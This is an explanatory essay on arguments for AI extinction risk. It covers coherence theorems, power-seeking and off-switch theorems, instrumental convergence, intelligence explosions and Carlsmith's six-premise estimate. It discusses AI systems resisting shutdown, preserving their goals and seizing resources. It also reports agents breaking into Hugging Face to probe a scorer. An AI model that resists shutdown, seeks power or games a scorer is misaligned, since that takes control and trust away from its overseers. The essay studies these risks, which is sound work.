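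Thornley concentrates on completeness, the condition that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, as it would with one of two equal piles of cash. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps cannot be described as an expected-utility maximiser.

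She can stop a trader from exploiting the gap by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Without this policy, she might start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album because she doesn't prefer either, then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason, and end up a dollar poorer. With the policy, she refuses the second swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar she gave up. Thornley argues that if she knows in advance which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this policy protects her from every money pump that depends on gaps and never makes her act against her preferences.

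The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four conditions in his book *Money-Pump Arguments*, but according to Thornley's essay, Gustafsson assumes completeness when arguing for the other three. One reader objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was peculiar, and proved a small theorem that an agent whom nobody can money-pump has no cycles in its preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that an agent can avoid cycles without being a maximiser. They agreed that coherence theorems alone can't show that AI is dangerous, though the reader thought there were other good reasons to expect AI to pursue goals. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

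This removes a reason to think that advanced AI must maximise something, though developers could still build a maximiser on purpose or train one by accident. Even a perfectly coherent system need not pursue only one thing. A single scale of utility can cover friendship, fairness and people's lives along with paperclips, just as a shopper can put a price on bread, books and a holiday.

### Do today's models have consistent preferences?

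Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs of coherence in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the models two at a time, in both orders, and asked which they would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the following formula predicted the answers as well as possible:

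$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ uses the bell curve to convert the gap between the two averages into a probability. If x's average is one point higher than y's and both have a spread of 1, the formula gives about a 76% chance that the model chooses x.

The formula fitted larger models better, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models produced one in less than 1% of trios. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

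Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. This resembles the tendency to preserve goals that Bostrom and Häggström expect, although the researchers add that it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their preferences.

These are stated preferences, and a model that writes "A" rather than "B" doesn't have to act on that choice. The design is also poor at detecting the gaps that Thornley describes. The models had to pick one of two options, and the researchers treated growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness. To tell a gap from indifference, they would have had to make one option slightly better and see whether the answer changed.

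The larger the models, the more similar their preferences were, which the researchers suspect is because companies train them on much of the same text. Larger models also tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. We wouldn't expect these patterns if goals varied freely with intelligence in practice. But not all the shared values were reassuring. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

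### Do they fail in a consistent direction?

A system with a stable wrong goal should go wrong in the same way again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model has high bias if it always picks the same wrong answer, and high variance if it picks a different wrong answer each time. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which runs from 0, when all the errors are consistent, to 1, when none are.

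The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers that took more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as those that took less, but their errors were much less consistent.

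As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal.

"Less consistent" can mislead because error-incoherence measures variance as a share of the total error. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, made up of 6 from bias and 4 from variance, and a larger one has an error of 3, made up of 1 and 2. Error-incoherence has risen from 40% to 67%, even though variance has halved. In one experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards a target. The larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they improved at aiming for the right target sooner than at following a steady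 path to it.

Averaging several of one model's answers also made its errors more consistent, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. A system that acts in the world can't usually try something 30 times and take the average, but other ways of checking its work might have a similar effect.

More importantly for the paperclip scenario, the tasks had correct answers, and the researchers didn't think training had rewarded the models for anything much different. They warn that if training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Bostrom's factory story describes that kind of failure, in which the AI faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI's aim departs from the one people trained it to have, and the researchers expect that kind of bias to shrink as models become more capable.

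The two studies are compatible because a model can rank outcomes consistently in one-letter answers and still act inconsistently during a long task. Neither study followed a model over weeks to see whether it had an aim of its own, and developers have since released more capable models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This unintended aim is more worrying than a slip in a multiple-choice test because the agents pursued it in the real world. But learning how a scorer works makes sense as a means to a good score, so this doesn't show whether the agents had any goal that would have outlasted the test.

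## Would almost any goal lead an AI to seek power, and could that end in extinction?

The paperclip maximiser tries to seize the world's resources because it can turn them into paperclips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, choosing another goal would not necessarily remove the danger, because agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. For example, money is useful to both a burglar and a charity worker.

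### Survival, goals and resources

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm, because any sufficiently advanced system will have certain "drives". He meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, so careful designers might be able to prevent the harm. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five means that he expects most intelligent agents to pursue: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

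Survival is the simplest example. Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. It can't calculate any more once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't fear death. It could also spread copies of itself, so that losing one would matter less. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that each copy would usually still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

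An AI also has a reason to keep its goal if it judges every option by the goal it has now. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes that rationality requires it to keep that goal. A man who gives up his ambition to play the piano and then stops practising hasn't failed to take the means to one of his goals, because playing the piano is no longer one of them. By the same reasoning, an AI that dropped its goal would not be acting irrationally.

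In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one reader replied that developers will probably build AIs that preserve their goals anyway. The reader thought that people roughly do this, that current AIs seem to do it a bit, and that nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. The reader thus gives up the claim that rationality alone protects an AI's goal, and relies instead on a prediction about what developers will build.

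*Rational agents have universal drives* uses the example of a chess-playing robot to explain why an AI might seek resources. The robot could play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors. Its seemingly harmless goal therefore gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

However, something can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort of getting it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Bostrom argues that because certain means would help most agents, most agents will probably pursue them. But whether they do depends on the time and resources required, the risk of failure and the alternatives. An AI that wants to bring someone a quart of milk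 as soon as possible would only delay itself by acquiring a data centre first.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. It considers two accounts, one based on probability, and argues that neither supports the dangerous form of the thesis.

### A small case with an off switch

Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off or stay on. If they switch it off, it ends up in one state and remains there. If it stays on, it can choose between three other end states and remain in whichever it likes. We don't know what it wants, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states, independently and from the same distribution, such as any number between 0 and 1. The AI then heads for the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to get the highest, so

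$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

If an AI could reach 99 end states by staying on and only one by shutting down, the probability that its favourite required staying on would be 99%. It would want to stay on to reach that outcome, not because it valued being on for its own sake.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into theorems. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses actions to move between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

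Turner and colleagues count the ways to assign any given set of rewards to the states, so their theorems don't require rewards to come from a particular distribution. Suppose the rewards in the small case are 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. Switching off gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18. Staying on is therefore best in three quarters of the arrangements, as it would be with any four different numbers. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that it is best in at least as many arrangements as the alternative.

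The result applies to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player. A dead player is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living one can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they average the best result an agent could get from there over all the rewards it might have:

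$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

*V*\* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from *s* onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more the agent values later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can't change it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. For a very patient agent in the small case, with rewards between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Being on with three end states to choose from has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (This 3/4 is an average reward, and it equals the earlier probability only because the draws are uniform.)

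### What the theorems leave open

The theorems assume a world with a finite number of states and an agent that always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation, and that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments. They still expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they haven't proved it.

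The general result about avoiding shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises only its average reward over an unlimited future. A temporary loss, however large, doesn't affect that average, so a one-time penalty for resisting its owners, for example, wouldn't change the agent's choice.

The word "most" can also mislead, because it gives every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, and developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

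The most powerful position is also not always the best one to move to. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second move is best with probability 2/3. Similarly, suppose a traveller is equally likely to prefer any of three cities. A train station serves all three, and a nearby bus stop serves two of them more directly. The station offers more options, but going there is a detour unless he wants the third city, so the bus stop is the better choice with probability 2/3.

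In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about an earlier version of the results, Turner called one of the relationships he had shown "a bit tautological" and softened his earlier description of it. He still thought there was a good chance that a fully general theorem existed.

The risk of extinction depends mostly on how an agent that keeps its options open would treat people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower anyone else. The theorems therefore support the claim that an AI with an arbitrary goal would often resist being switched off, but they don't show that it would try to take over the world.

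### If an AI's desires were random

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that the desires of a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would be random, and asks what we could then predict about her behaviour. Sia can care about anything, including both outcomes and how she reaches them. For example, if she loves calculating π, she might not want to stop in order to use humanity's atoms for something else.

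Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two options. With three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, and actions that give her more choices later, which agrees with the small case above. In many decisions she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to take the first prize. If she values each of the three possible outcomes independently and in the same way, then two thirds of the time the best outcome will be one in which she keeps her desires.

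Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk death. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing opens up many more possible plans, random desires would usually lead her to play.

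Killing everyone might not increase Sia's options either. Other agents force her to make decisions, so a world without people could leave her fewer to make. People would also react unpredictably to an attempt to exterminate them, so the attempt might leave more to chance. Gallow adds that "more likely" can still mean very unlikely. If people are asked for a number between one and a billion, hardly anyone will say 500,000,000, even though it is a more likely answer than 456,034.

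His results offer only limited reassurance. If Sia had only two options, disempowering humanity or leaving it alone, random desires would lead her to disempower it half the time. Gallow also proves that when she has *n* options, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one, which is 25% for three options and about 0.2% for ten. Even 0.2% is very high if one of the ten is to exterminate us. A real superintelligence would have far more than ten options, which would make this minimum negligible. Even so, his argument shows only that rational planning wouldn't make most random desires dangerous, not that a system with random desires would be safe.

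The assumption that an AI's desires would be random is the weaker part of the case for danger. Gallow sets aside the possibility that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. He concludes that we need to find out what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any, and that nobody can do this by reasoning alone.

### Some power or all of it

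In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but argues that the argument for extinction depends on a much stronger claim. A wide range of agents would have to pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He calls this "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". Thorstad wants money, and robbing a bank would get him some, but he wouldn't do it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

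Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without wanting to destroy all its competitors, since it may give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

However, a little weight may not restrain an AI with an unlimited goal, because the gains from a takeover can outweigh it. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), but he thinks defenders of the argument still have to show that developers will build such agents. Some misaligned AIs would not be dangerous, such as one that slightly overvalues drinking green tea.

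Thorstad tests the counting argument with an example called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states where the AI can count sheep but never leave. In a small version, with ten sheep-counting states and three states available outside, the argument gives a 10 in 13 chance, about 77%, that the AI's favourite state is in Dreamland. If this reasoning is sound, developers can solve the problem by telling their AI about Dreamland. But if it fails because a clever AI would see that the ten states are much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an AI would do.

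Defenders can reply that people build AI to do things in the outside world, such as writing software, and that an AI can't do them in Dreamland. This seems a good reason to expect an AI to avoid Dreamland, and perhaps to avoid being switched off. But it depends on which goals training produces, and the theorems don't establish that.

Thorstad makes the same point about people. A man who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values he gives to these four outcomes, he would prefer a crime in three quarters of the arrangements, just as three quarters favoured staying on. But we wouldn't conclude he was lucky to turn out decent, because his values came from his upbringing, not from a shuffle.

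In a forum discussion that Jannes Elstner took part in, one side put the objection more technically, arguing that the theorems describe what happens when someone selects from a collection of possible agents, which is weaker than proving that a particular agent will seek power. The other side accepted this about Turner's work but pointed to research by Victoria Krakovna that extends the theorems towards trained agents.

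Whether training shapes an AI's goals as intended or leaves them to chance is an empirical question. Thorstad reviews several cases in which simple systems learned the wrong thing. One was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to open chests with keys, but learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

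Thorstad doubts that such failures will become catastrophic, since language models understand far more about what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused on moral grounds.

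That is decent evidence that current models understand the instruction, but weaker evidence of how they would act. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong, but they did it anyway, apparently to learn how a scorer worked. Omohundro predicted this kind of behaviour for his chess robot, and it shows that a capable system can do what is useful for its goal even when that harms other people. But the break-in was very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, so it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

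Thorstad also criticises an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which divides the universe into regions and lets an AI move resources between them. If the AI gives no weight to the region where people live, it will strip that region of resources to improve the others. Thorstad replies that the designers could give our region a large weight, and the AI would then send resources to us. This is true in the model, where someone simply chooses the weight. Nobody can set a modern AI's goals so directly, so his reply leaves the practical problem of alignment unsolved.

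### Can AI speed up its own development?

An AI that wanted to take over would still need the ability to do it. In Bostrom's story, it might gain that ability within days. The usual explanation for such rapid progress is that AI will do AI research itself, and each system will design a better successor. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced this idea in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion".

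Whether such a process would sustain itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first round of automated research raises an AI's ability by 10 points on some scale, and every later round adds 80% as much as the one before. The total gain can never exceed

$$\frac{10}{1-0.8} = 50$$

points. If every round adds 120% as much as the one before, the total passes 1,800 points after 20 rounds and continues to grow. In both cases AI is improving AI, so evidence that AI helps with research doesn't tell us which case we are in.

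Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research. If researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half waiting for experiments, an AI that writes code instantly will only double their speed. To speed them up further, it would have to shorten the experiments or make do with fewer of them.

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous researcher. They agreed that AI could start to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the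 most severe and urgent AI risks.

Those 20 don't represent the whole field, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on related subjects, or through recommendations from other participants. The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret, because company researchers may know more about unreleased systems but may also have more reason to believe their work will transform the world.

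The interviews are more than a year old, and AI systems have become much more capable since. At the time, Field and colleagues wrote that AI had not yet been able to improve itself recursively. Settling whether the gains from self-improvement would grow or shrink from one round to the next would require measurements over several generations of models, not just opinions, and outsiders may not get to see those measurements. Of the 20 participants with a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

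### One dominant system or many

Secrecy also affects whether one AI could get far ahead of the others. Twelve of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said a company might keep its best model to itself to avoid helping its competitors. If research does accelerate itself, a company that started a few months earlier could build up a large lead. But ten mentioned financial pressure to release models, which would help competitors keep up.

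If several systems of similar ability exist, an AI that tries to take over may have to defeat other AIs as well as people. On the other hand, more systems means more possible attempts. Suppose each has a 1% chance of success and 100 of them try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since people would presumably respond to the first few failures by switching systems off and tightening security. The danger from many systems therefore depends a good deal on whether early failures are visible and whether anyone acts on them. Rival AIs might also cooperate with each other against people, in which case their number would offer little protection.

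### From power to extinction

Extinction requires more than a successful takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so an AI would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million people. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would still leave eight million survivors. This is why sceptics in the institute's tournament doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down people in remote places.

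But an AI that had permanent control of the planet might not need to hunt anyone. In Bostrom's story, people die because the AI uses up the things they live on. This could take decades, and living somewhere remote would only delay the survivors' deaths. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger against a sudden attack than against an AI that nobody can remove.

The outcome also depends on how much the AI wants. One that needed a fixed amount of computing power might leave most of the Earth alone, and one that cared even slightly about people might set some of it aside for us. Humanity could then survive but never regain control, which would be permanent disempowerment. Extinction would require the AI to gain lasting control, learn to run power stations and factories without human workers, and want so much of the planet that no room was left for people. Instrumental convergence gives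 some reason to expect an AI to seek more control than its designers intended, but whether it would want that much of the planet depends on its final goal.

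## Can the probability be calculated step by step?

Several things would have to happen in turn for AI to take control of humanity's future. Someone who finds the overall probability hard to judge can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. Yoshua Bengio has done this with two steps. Joseph Carlsmith used six in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and his calculation has become the standard example.

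Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware", and asks what would have to be true by 2070 for them to cause an existential catastrophe.

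| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can build APS systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | They have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
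| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every figure after the first is conditional on all the premises above it. The 40% for disempowerment, for instance, applies to a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Multiplying is sound as long as the figures really are conditional, because for any three events

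$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

and the pattern continues for six.

Carlsmith's result, about 5%, is the probability of existential catastrophe, not extinction. He never estimates how likely people are to die once they have lost power. Christiano gives roughly even odds that most people die in a takeover. Multiplying the two estimates gives about a 2.5% chance that most people die by 2070, and the chance that everyone dies is lower.

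Carlsmith also tried not to assume that AI systems maximise a single quantity. His calculation therefore doesn't depend on anything like a paperclip maximiser, though it does depend on instrumental convergence.

### Where the six figures came from

Carlsmith expects planning to help with a great many tasks, so he thinks people will want systems that can plan. He leaves the other 20% mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do the work instead.

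Developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, so Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty can be reasonable even if it is very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. Developers can limit what the system can do, test it before release and train it hard against any power-seeking they observe. A system might hide its intentions during testing, but Carlsmith considers that a fairly specific behaviour and doesn't know how common it would be.

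He expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings before anything does a trillion dollars of damage, and companies have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale. But he is pessimistic about international cooperation and thinks less responsible developers will put pressure on the rest. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control, so he puts the probability that the damage would grow that far below 50%.

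He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as one that starts when somebody accidentally releases a dangerous system. He also had more general doubts, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the six premises. Greater confidence that APS systems are coming can't easily explain the change, because even raising the timelines premise to 100% would bring the product only to 7.9%. Doubling the figure for disempowerment to 80% would raise it above 10%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, an exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carlsmith said he was thinking of revising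 that figure, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had allowed.

### How far the answer can move

Carlsmith repeated the calculation with low and high figures for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Nobody has to be certain of doom to reach the top of that range. Someone who considers each premise likely, and gives all six 85%, gets

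$$0.85^{6} \approx 0.38$$

or 38%. With 50% for each premise the total is 1.6%, and with 95% it is 74%. Carlsmith's own figures give the same total as six premises at 61% each. So a person who finds each premise somewhat more plausible than he does can end up with a risk seven times as high, and may not notice how much of the difference comes from the multiplication.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

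Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate probabilities this way. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains his objection with an example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures now implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

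The 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015, since Trump's success surprised a lot of people. Silver's more likely mistake was setting the probabilities for the later stages too low. A candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of winning the next should be well above 50%. People find it hard to predict how much a run of surprises would change their minds.

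The same mistake could greatly reduce an estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and that developers and governments will turn out to be either careless or careful, with equal probability. If they are careless, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Before anything has happened, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But once one step has happened, the world is probably a careless one, which raises the chance of another step to 82%. After two steps, the chance of the last is 89%. The correct product is

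$$0.5 \times 0.82 \times 0.89 \approx 0.365$$

or 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

Carlsmith accepts that the premises may share causes of this kind, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, civilisation's general incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he doubts that everything is connected, since the technical difficulty of alignment shouldn't depend much on when AI arrives or how well governments respond.

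In a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, humanity has several layers of protection and perishes only if they all fail. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, because of how the layers depend on each other, someone with no idea how strong they are should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

Another part of the objection is that people prefer probabilities near 50%. Soares points out that if someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, the product will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

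Carlsmith had also prepared a version with three premises. He gave 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a catastrophic loss of power, which multiply to 4.6%. If his answer depended mainly on the number of steps, halving that number should have raised the total considerably, and it didn't. This is a weak test, though, because he already knew the result from six premises and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of them.

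A more revealing test is to multiply people's answers for the steps and compare the result with the overall estimate they give separately. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave six figures that multiply to 44%, but put the overall risk at 65%. One superforecaster's figures multiply to 0.4%, against an overall estimate of 15%, while another's multiply to 16%, against 12%. Soares himself got 77% with three steps and 69% with six. Yet in a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, the overall estimates roughly matched the products. Listing steps evidently lowers some people's answers but not everyone's, and a mismatch doesn't show which of a person's two answers is better.

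Carlsmith's main reply is that some claims do require many things to be true. One example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who refused to split that prediction into its separate conditions would miss how improbable it is. A forecaster therefore has to judge how many separate conditions a claim involves, and no rule about the right number of steps can replace that judgement.

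### Does everything have to go wrong, or everything have to go right?

In Carlsmith's calculation, six things have to go wrong, and humanity escapes if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks he has this the wrong way round, because there are many ways to lose control of AI and survival needs several successes at once. He illustrates this with three conditions for humanity to reach 2070 alive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone who tried to be suitably cautious might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, so that

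$$0.5 \times 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.225$$

Humanity would then have a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares doesn't endorse these figures. He uses them to show that the same cautious habit can produce either a low risk of catastrophe or a low chance of survival, depending on which outcome the forecaster splits into steps.

Carlsmith tried to guard against the effects of wording by restating his premises in positive terms, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. As Soares notes, this doesn't meet the objection. In the positive version, a single success is still enough to avoid catastrophe, so it has to give the same answer.

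Carlsmith has a good reply to the three conditions, however. They give 22.5% only if humanity certainly dies when any of them fails, and it might not. A less competent group of researchers could still solve an easy problem, for instance. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of survival even when at least one condition fails. Its overall chance is then

$$0.225 + 0.775 \times 0.5 \approx 0.61$$

A list of requirements for either survival or catastrophe can mislead by leaving out other ways that outcome could happen.

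Carlsmith's premises are easier to defend as requirements for AI to disempower humanity. It's hard to see how AI could do that without causing a trillion dollars of damage at some point. The exceptions are mostly cases where people build dangerous systems without a strong incentive, perhaps out of curiosity, or where alignment is easy and they get it wrong anyway. Carlsmith thinks these account for well under half of the danger. But even if he chose the right premises, his probabilities for them may be too low, and Soares thinks most of them are.

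### Steps left out

A calculation can also overstate the risk if it leaves out a necessary step. For example, a misaligned AI might decide that a takeover isn't worth attempting, because people would switch it off if it failed. Carlsmith has since acknowledged that in his 2021 report he didn't look closely enough at the trade-offs facing an AI that isn't powerful enough to be sure of success.

An AI that decides against seizing power doesn't cause a high-impact failure, so Carlsmith's 65% estimate for such failures should already include that possibility, and no seventh premise is needed. If the estimate ignored a 50% chance that the systems would hold back, correcting it would halve it to 32.5% and reduce the overall probability to about 2.6%.

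Splitting the premise in two would make this kind of oversight easier to spot. Carlsmith thought it might be valuable to expand his argument into many more premises for this reason, but didn't attempt it. But each added premise also gives people another chance to write down a middling number. Arbital warns that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to keep adding stages, and someone who wants a high answer has the opposite temptation.

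### When the inputs are uncertain

Carlsmith multiplied together a single probability for each premise, though he was very unsure of all of them. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) argues that using single figures hides important information about the risk. Bates, whose background is in health economics, ran the survey of 42 people mentioned above, which asked about steps like Carlsmith's but without the 2070 deadline. Ordinary averages of the answers put the risk between 10% and 50%. Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed, which works with a range of possible values for each step. This gave a best estimate of 1.6% and a better than even chance that the risk in our world is below 3%.

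For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%. For each step, we consider both values equally likely. Unlike in the careless and careful worlds, knowing one step's probability wouldn't help us estimate the others, so all eight combinations are equally likely.

| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Probability of catastrophe in each |
|---|---|---|
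| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean probability across the eight combinations is 12.5%, the same as if we had given each step 50%. But half of the combinations give 0.9% or less, and only one gives more than the mean, because the product is small unless every step has a high probability.

The mean is the right summary for someone who has to act before learning more. If eight aircraft had these probabilities of crashing and a passenger had to board one at random, the passenger's chance of a crash would be 12.5%, even though most of the aircraft are much safer than that. Humanity would be in the same position if it had to decide today how much to spend on precautions.

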